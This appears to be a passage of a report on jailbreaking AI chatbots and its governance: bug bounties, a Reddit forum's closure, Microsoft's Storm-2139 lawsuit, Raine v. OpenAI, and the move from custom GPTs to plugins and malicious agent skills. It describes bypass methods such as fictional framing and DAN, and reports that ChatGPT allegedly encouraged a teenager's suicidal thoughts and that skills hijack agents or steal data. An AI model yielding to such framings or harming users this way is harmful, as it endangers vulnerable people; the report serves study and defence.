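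Cutting the questions from ten to five makes the challenge much easier for a given prompt. A prompt with an independent 80% chance on each question would get all ten answers about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). OpenAI may have made the offer more generous because it expected jailbreaks to be harder to find, or because it wanted more people to take part.

The reward may still not cover the cost of finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI's toolkit ran up an estimated cost of over $14,000 without finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who spent that much would need at least a 28% chance of winning $50,000 to break even, and would have needed at least a 56% chance at the old rate. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 challenges, OpenAI promised the full sum only to the first person to succeed, so someone slower could do equally good work and receive less or nothing.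 The bounties probably best suit experts who already know a promising method, because their costs are much lower.

The bounties are a poor fit for most other jailbreakers. OpenAI chooses participants from applicants and a list of vetted testers. In both of the challenges with published question counts, it required a non-disclosure agreement covering the prompts, the answers, the findings and all messages about them, so Pliny could not have posted screenshots of a winning entry. The bounties also cover a narrow subject, and a method for making every custom GPT write phishing emails would not qualify.

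Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs continuously on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. Anthropic uses it to find universal jailbreaks that defeat the Constitutional Classifiers. One of the program's stated aims is to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, which could bring in reports from people who have merely come across one.

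In 2026 Anthropic opened a similar channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and proposed a scale for jailbreak severity, so that companies and governments could discuss the risk in the same terms. In its dispute with Pliny over Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the answers in Pliny's screenshots didn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information, according to SecurityWeek. The first group may have come from the weaker model that takes over after a block, though the company didn't specify this in its reported comments. An agreed scale would let outsiders check such judgements, which matters because a company has an interest in rating jailbreaks of its own models as minor.

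### Publishing a jailbreak or reporting it

People who publish jailbreaks argue that defenders learn from them. The low success rates of copied prompts by 2025 support this, as does OpenAI's November 2023 patch, which missed some obscure prompts. Publicity also pressures companies, as the BBC's questions about Mindgard's prompt seem to have done.

The main objection to publishing a jailbreak is that anyone can use it until the operator patches it. Visitors could use Godmode GPT for a few hours, and a jailbreak could remain usable for weeks if fixing it requires retraining the model. Publication also puts other companies' chatbots at risk, because a prompt written for one may work on another, as Mindgard's did on Grok.

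Software researchers often deal with this conflict by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a delay. This also seems reasonable for jailbreaks if the researcher tells every affected company and the companies respond. It works less well than for software, though, because a small rewording may revive a patched jailbreak and make the published description useful again.

Researchers have asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Testers need this protection because a company's terms may forbid their work. X's terms, for example, prohibit any attempt to override Grok's safety controls, whatever the reason, which testers must do to check whether the controls hold. Anthropic tells security researchers on HackerOne that it appreciates good-faith work, and asks them to register any test accounts with a special email address. This helps it distinguish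 testers from attackers, but it doesn't help someone who finds a jailbreak by accident on an ordinary account.

A promise that covered anyone claiming to be a researcher would be easy to abuse. It could instead depend on what the person did, such as whether they reported the jailbreak promptly, produced only the harmful material the test required, and involved no real people. The Reddit user with the photo of the woman in the sari would fail the last condition.

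### The closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on 18 December 2025. PiunikaWeb reports that members got no warning and that visitors found a notice that the forum had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Some users speculated that the rule applied because their prompts might disrupt Reddit's data-sharing deals with companies such as OpenAI.

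r/ChatGPTJailbreak may have been banned for a simpler reason, which is that users traded ways of making images that strip women in photos to bikinis. *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (Drecksler, 2025), a WIRED investigation, names the forum as one of the places where this happened. After WIRED contacted Reddit, its safety team removed the request and the altered picture. A spokesperson said that Reddit's rules prohibit nonconsensual intimate media and that the forum had broken site rules. But Rule 8 doesn't usually cover such media, so it isn't certain that the images caused the ban.

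PiunikaWeb says the ban looks like part of a coordinated effort, since X announced its new terms in the same week and GitHub was removing collections of jailbreaks. The timing is weak evidence of coordination, because X published the change as part of a general revision of its terms and Reddit was dealing with an embarrassing press enquiry.

Displaced members soon began joining Discord groups, and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms that no single company controls. The closure may have made jailbreaks harder to find for casual users, who had been able to use a web search. It may also have made defenders' work harder, because anyone at OpenAI could read the Reddit forum, whereas prompts shared in closed Discord groups can take months to surface elsewhere, as those in the "Anarchy" family did.

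### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit concerns a group it calls Storm-2139. Members allegedly gathered AI service customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into the accounts, altered what the services could do, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful material. Much of that material was sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels; and users, who made the images.

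Visitors to jailbroken bots on Poe or FlowGPT got much the same convenience as Storm-2139's customers, since somebody else had done the technical work. But Storm-2139's customers were also using other people's accounts, and the owners could be billed for that use.

Microsoft filed the suit in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, against ten people it couldn't yet identify. The judge authorised the company to seize a website central to the operation, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February, names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and lists seven users whom Microsoft knows only by alias or country. Microsoft also identified a person in Illinois but dropped its claims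 against them for the time being, to avoid complications if prosecutors brought a criminal case.

Microsoft asks for damages and for court orders to stop the group. Its main claims rest on four federal laws:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers.
- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting round technical measures that protect copyrighted works.
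- The Lanham Act, which covers trademarks.
- The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which lawmakers wrote for organised crime.

It adds two claims under Virginia law, for interfering with its property and its contracts.

Microsoft's case, as the company presents it, depends on the stolen credentials. Someone who pastes DAN into their own ChatGPT account has stolen nothing, though they may be breaking a contract. Microsoft's customer agreement, for example, forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations". Breaking a contract is much less serious than entering a computer system with someone else's credentials, so even a complete victory for Microsoft would leave it unclear whether an ordinary jailbreak is illegal.

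Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, but three of the seven unidentified users apparently made nothing that broke its rules. Perhaps they just wanted to use an AI service without paying the normal price. The number of customers is uncertain. The sender of one email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single relay server had more than 3,500 users, but seems to have been trying to shift blame onto other members.

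The seizure set off accusations within the group, and some people posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft considers this reaction a sign that the suit works as a deterrent. The members were clearly alarmed, but that doesn't show that they stopped. In February 2025 the company was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere. The clearest outcome so far is the loss of the website. Microsoft's timeline of such operations, which runs to June 2026, includes the seizure but no judgment or arrest in this case. Microsoft would probably have mentioned any, since the timeline lists arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two phishing businesses.

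### Who is responsible when a guardrail fails

Microsoft sued the people who got round the guardrails, but in *Raine v. OpenAI* the operator is being sued and blames the user. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents.

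OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and that he had got past the chatbot's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as saying they were about a fictional character. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, and that he had found information elsewhere.

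Adam's parents allege that OpenAI weakened the guardrail itself by removing a protection that ended conversations about suicide and telling the model to assume that users had good intentions. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that nobody acted. If that is right, his excuse about a character matters less, because OpenAI had a warning that didn't depend on believing him. The lawsuit is ongoing, so it is unclear how much weight a court will give the terms of use.

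OpenAI's argument would be stronger if getting past the warnings had taken skill. The government testers who spent seven hours on a biology jailbreak could hardly claim the chatbot had misled them about what they were doing. Saying the request is for a story takes seconds, and users posted that method the day ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI had long known about it. But novelists do ask about suicide, and the model cannot check who is typing. It seems fair to expect more of an operator when a workaround is easy and well known and the likely victim is the user.

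Responsibility is more divided in a jailbroken custom GPT because the builder, not the user, wrote the jailbreak. Terms that make users responsible for their prompts therefore fit this case poorly. SpaceXSI's terms go further and require users, as far as the law allows, to cover the company's losses from claims about their use of Grok. Few individuals could pay for a serious claim.

In June 2026, the US government responded to the bypass of Fable 5 by putting the burden on the developer, with an export control order that also covered Mythos 5. *Feds freaked over Fable 5* (Lyons, 2026) reports criticism from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who said she was the only outside expert to have read the research behind the order. She thought the researchers had made a very short, ordinary coding request that hardly amounted to a jailbreak. If she is right, the case was more about how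 much help with code the model should give to anyone than about a user defeating a guardrail.

### Turning to other models and resold access

People who lose access to one chatbot can use another, download an open-weight model or buy access from a reseller. The Storm-2139 case is fairly good evidence of demand for resold access. Microsoft restricted its Azure OpenAI Service to customers who met its eligibility criteria, so some of the group's buyers presumably couldn't have signed up themselves.

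The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen noticeably since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap, efficient open models or with access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). Guardrails and bans may have pushed them to these sources, but low prices could explain the choice equally well, and neither that article nor UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* mentions attackers who had lost an account. UA.News also notes that free autonomous tools for testing network security appeared during the year, which may account for much of the rise.

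Attackers lose less capability than they used to by switching to an open model. Lawfare, a website on law and security, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released one to two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi performed competitively with them on structured cybersecurity tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Attackers who need to find and exploit vulnerabilities still have a reason to get round the guardrails of a leading commercial model, but those who only want to try weak passwords on thousands of systems have much less reason to do so.

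Resold access still runs on the operator's servers, so the operator can log requests and cancel stolen keys. It can also ask a court to seize the reseller's website, as Microsoft did. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account that can be banned, and the model's developer has no record of what they ask.

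## The retirement of custom GPTs and the move to plugins, 2026

OpenAI plans to switch off custom GPTs on 11 December 2026. The jailbroken ones will disappear with the rest, including any that OpenAI's reviewers never found. Their instructions may survive, though, because builders can move them into plugins, the add-ons that OpenAI offers as a replacement. (OpenAI used the same name for an earlier kind of ChatGPT add-on in 2023.)

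### The timetable

In April 2026 OpenAI seemed to plan on replacing custom GPTs with workspace agents, which its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) called "an evolution of GPTs". Business and education customers can share these agents within their organisation and leave them running on long tasks. Custom GPTs would stay available while teams tried the agents, and OpenAI promised an easy way to convert GPTs into agents. By September OpenAI was recommending plugins instead.

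| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 22 April 2026 | OpenAI launches workspace agents |
| By 18 August 2026 | Personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs |
| 26 October 2026 | Affected Enterprise workspaces can no longer create GPTs |
| 11 December 2026 | Standard retirement date |
| 11 February 2027 | Retirement date for exempted workspaces |

The rule took effect no later than 18 August 2026, when a forum post, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted it from OpenAI's help pages. Under the rule, someone with a personal account who lost a jailbroken GPT could no longer publish a new one, as the builder of Vortex GPT had in 2024. But owners could still edit their existing GPTs, so a builder with an old, harmless bot might have been able to rewrite its instructions.

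Enterprise customers got an extra month to create GPTs. The schedule reproduced by the software vendor Pickaxe gave 25 September as the last date for creating them, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* record the cutoff on 26 October. The cutoff doesn't apply to FedRAMP workspaces, which meet a US government security standard for cloud services. OpenAI will retire GPTs in February in those workspaces and in others with an approved deferral.

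The December date has not changed so far. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Is Retiring Two Voice Modes Dec. 11* (2026) reported it in November, and Blanco's *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (2026) repeated it on 2 December. Blanco writes that links to custom GPTs will lead to an inaccessible page after retirement.

### The reasons OpenAI gives

OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* states that plugins can combine reusable instructions with connected apps, so that a builder's guidance works alongside the tools and information a task needs. This explains little, since a custom GPT could already combine instructions, files and apps.

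The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore gives a fuller explanation. A custom GPT keeps its instructions, knowledge and connections in one package, so a company with a hundred GPTs that use the same customer database has to set up the connection a hundred times. With plugins, ChatGPT runs the conversation, and the company can reuse the same instructions and apps in different combinations. The newspaper also interprets the move as a change of strategy, from a shop of small chatbots to one general assistant that loads extra skills when it needs them, which fits the design of plugins well. There is no sign that jailbreaks influenced the decision.

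### What a plugin contains

A plugin can contain skills, connected apps or both. Skills are the part most relevant to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* defines them as reusable workflows that can include instructions, examples and code. The apps can run on an MCP server, an outside server that gives the model tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

França (2026) explains in *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados* that when a builder migrates a custom GPT, its instructions become a skill, its knowledge files become reference documents, and its connected apps carry over. Builders will often have to rebuild custom actions as supported connectors or MCP servers. The original GPT stays online until the retirement date, but nobody can edit it.

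Users of a custom GPT don't move to the new plugin automatically. According to the Peruvian news site enlinea.pe, an OpenAI notice tells builders that they must share the plugin separately and should test it, because it may behave differently. Anyone who relied on a jailbroken GPT will therefore need its builder to make a plugin and share a new link or file.

A custom GPT's instructions applied to the whole conversation. Plugins work within ordinary ChatGPT, which brings in an installed plugin when it seems relevant or when the user calls it by name. A jailbreak in a skill would therefore have no effect in a conversation where ChatGPT didn't load the skill.

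It is also unclear how much authority ChatGPT gives a skill. If it treats a skill as developer text, like a custom GPT's instructions, a jailbreak may work about as well in a skill as it did in a GPT. If it treats the skill more like an attached file, the jailbreak should be weaker. Wei and colleagues' system-prompt experiment suggests the difference could be large, but nobody seems to have published a similar test for skills.

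### Review before publication

Plugins face stricter checks than custom GPTs did, at least on the way into OpenAI's public directory.

| | Custom GPT | Plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the instructions | The builder, in a form | The creator, in a chat with OpenAI's Plugin Creator or in files |
| Checks before public listing | Automated checks, with some human review | Automated scans, then a review team's approval |
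| Who can read the instructions | The builder and chosen colleagues, though visitors can often extract them | The creator and anyone who has the plugin's files |
| How people share it | By link or in the GPT Store | By invitation, workspace link, workspace directory, public directory or ZIP file |
| How the creator changes published instructions | By updating the live version | By submitting a new ZIP file for checks and review |

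OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit a form of jailbreaking without using the term. A plugin's descriptions must not "override platform instructions or safeguards" or conceal what the plugin does, even through encoded instructions. Every plugin must also be suitable for users aged 13 and over, which rules out the sexual role play that made some early jailbreak prompts popular. Skills go through an automatic scan and must comply with OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI can remove an approved plugin if it later finds a violation.

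OpenAI requires people to verify their publishing name before they submit anything. The GPT Store let builders verify a website instead. Verifying names should make it harder to return under a new account after a removal, though someone could still use another person's identity.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a process in which the creator uploads a ZIP file, waits for the automated findings and fixes any required issues, but can leave other findings for the review team to consider. If the team rejects the plugin, it explains why by email, and the creator can appeal by replying. This is an improvement on the early GPT Store, where some builders lost a bot without learning which rule they had broken.

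The new process also covers later edits, which were a gap in the old one. Changed skills need a new ZIP file, which gets its own checks and review outcome.

The checks are weaker for skills-only plugins. Creators of plugins with an MCP server have to supply five test cases where the plugin should work, three where it should decline to act, and a video of the tests, but creators of skills-only plugins don't have to supply any of these. Yet skills-only plugins are the closest equivalent of a typical jailbroken GPT, since most misused GPTs in Shen and colleagues' study worked without tools. OpenAI reserves the right to set additional eligibility requirements for skills-only plugins, which may partly make up for the weaker checks.

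The other weak point is the plugin's MCP server, which OpenAI scans daily once the plugin is public. Eligible changes go live after automated checks, without a new submission, and OpenAI holds back any tool whose new description fails the scan. But the scan seems to cover mainly the tools' descriptions, and a server could still return different text during a conversation, so the risk of prompt injection is much the same as with a custom GPT's actions.

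### Sharing a plugin as a file

In the notice that enlinea.pe describes, OpenAI warns that it won't accept every plugin submitted to the directory, but says creators can also download a plugin as a ZIP file and send it to people directly. Recipients then add it to ChatGPT through the directory's upload option.

This weakens OpenAI's power to remove a jailbreak. When OpenAI removed Godmode GPT, everyone lost access at once. If a thousand people upload the same ZIP file, each has a separate copy, and removing the creator's copy needn't affect the others. Even if OpenAI deleted every copy from its servers, people would still have the files on their computers.

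OpenAI may still be able to stop the plugin when someone uploads it. It scans individually uploaded skills before they become available and can mark them "Needs Review" or "Blocked". OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* doesn't mention a scan for privately uploaded plugins, but it would be odd to check a skill on its own and ignore the same skill inside a ZIP file. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether the scan looks for jailbreaks or mainly for code that could harm the user. If it does look for jailbreaks, OpenAI would have to recognise the text each time someone uploads it, as with a prompt that people paste from a forum. A hypothetical scan that recognised 95% of a thousand uploaded copies would leave 50 in use.

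Employers have more control. Members of an Enterprise workspace can't upload plugins unless an administrator allows it, and administrators can delete a skill for everyone. Administrators can also import a collection of plugins from the code-hosting site GitHub and have it update daily. Whoever controls that collection could change the instructions for an entire company within about a day, apparently without going through the public directory's review.

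File sharing also has disadvantages for jailbreakers. The builder of a jailbroken GPT could update it for every visitor at once, but someone who shares a ZIP file has to send out a new one for each recipient to upload. Old copies may remain long after they stop working. Recipients can also open the file and read the jailbreak, so one of them could easily pass it to OpenAI, whereas a GPT's visitors first had to extract the instructions.

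A skill file can also be moved from one company's service to another's. OpenAI lets developers upload some skills packaged for Anthropic's Claude, and its submission portal converts them to OpenAI's format. Moving a skill the other way shouldn't be difficult either, because skills are mostly plain text. OpenAI can't remove a copy from a rival's service, although the jailbreak may not work on the rival's model.

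### Builders' complaints

Builders have complained about the move since it began. One described the experience as "One Month of Work Leading to a Dead End!" Many of the complaints concern access. A thread on OpenAI's community forum titled "OpenAI's Custom GPT -> plugin migration raises access concerns" had 44 replies and 2,939 views in mid-October, and 112 replies and 4,329 views by 18 November.

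Several threads from October are about rejected plugins. In two, builders say they could not upload a corrected ZIP file after a rejection, although OpenAI's instructions say to do so. In others, builders say plugin creation failed even though they had already verified their identity or organisation. Judging by the thread titles, these problems look more like technical faults than disputes about forbidden content. Most of the threads had only a few replies, and we can't tell from the forum what share of plugins OpenAI rejects.

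The faults in plugin review matter for guardrails mainly because a builder who can't get a harmless plugin approved may share it as a ZIP file instead. The more people get used to installing plugins from files, the less suspicious a harmful one will look.

### Malicious skills in public directories

No published study appears to have examined malicious or jailbreaking skills in OpenAI's plugin directory. Researchers have studied other public collections of skills, but mostly to find ones that attack the person who installs them. A skill that only makes a chatbot answer forbidden questions might not count as malicious in these studies, because people who install a jailbreak usually want it to work.

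*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious by observing their behaviour. The true share could be higher because the researchers counted only confirmed cases. The malicious skills mainly either stole data or hijacked the agent, the AI system that uses the skill. A single actor who imitated known brands accounted for 54.1% of the observed activity. All 157 skills disappeared after the researchers reported them, a better result than Shen and colleagues got from their first report to OpenAI. But removing a skill from a directory doesn't necessarily remove the copies people have already installed.

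The best comparison with OpenAI's directory may be ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, scanned ClawHub's listings and confirmed 76 highly malicious cases, including skills that installed malware or sent private data elsewhere. The count includes copies of the same skill under different names or authors, so the number of distinct attacks is smaller. It also leaves out flagged skills that nobody had time to check. Attackers often uploaded many skills at once and republished the same one under a new name, and both problems also occurred in the GPT Store. OpenAI's identity checks and human review should make mass uploads harder, but they don't apply to files that people share privately.

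Automated scans of skills also have limits. The detector in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found malicious skills that anyone could install from three live marketplaces, and the researchers reported them before publishing. But the detector reads only a skill's main instruction file, so an attacker could put the harmful part in the code or other documents that a skill can include.

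Researchers also disagree about what to count, as they did with custom GPTs. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) reports that Nöther and colleagues found most of 473 popular skills could carry out a malicious action in some configuration. That measures how far an attacker could misuse a skill, not whether its creator meant harm. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 versions of skills and noted that a skill with harmless content can still be risky if it gives the agent too much authority. Removing every such skill would also remove many useful ones.
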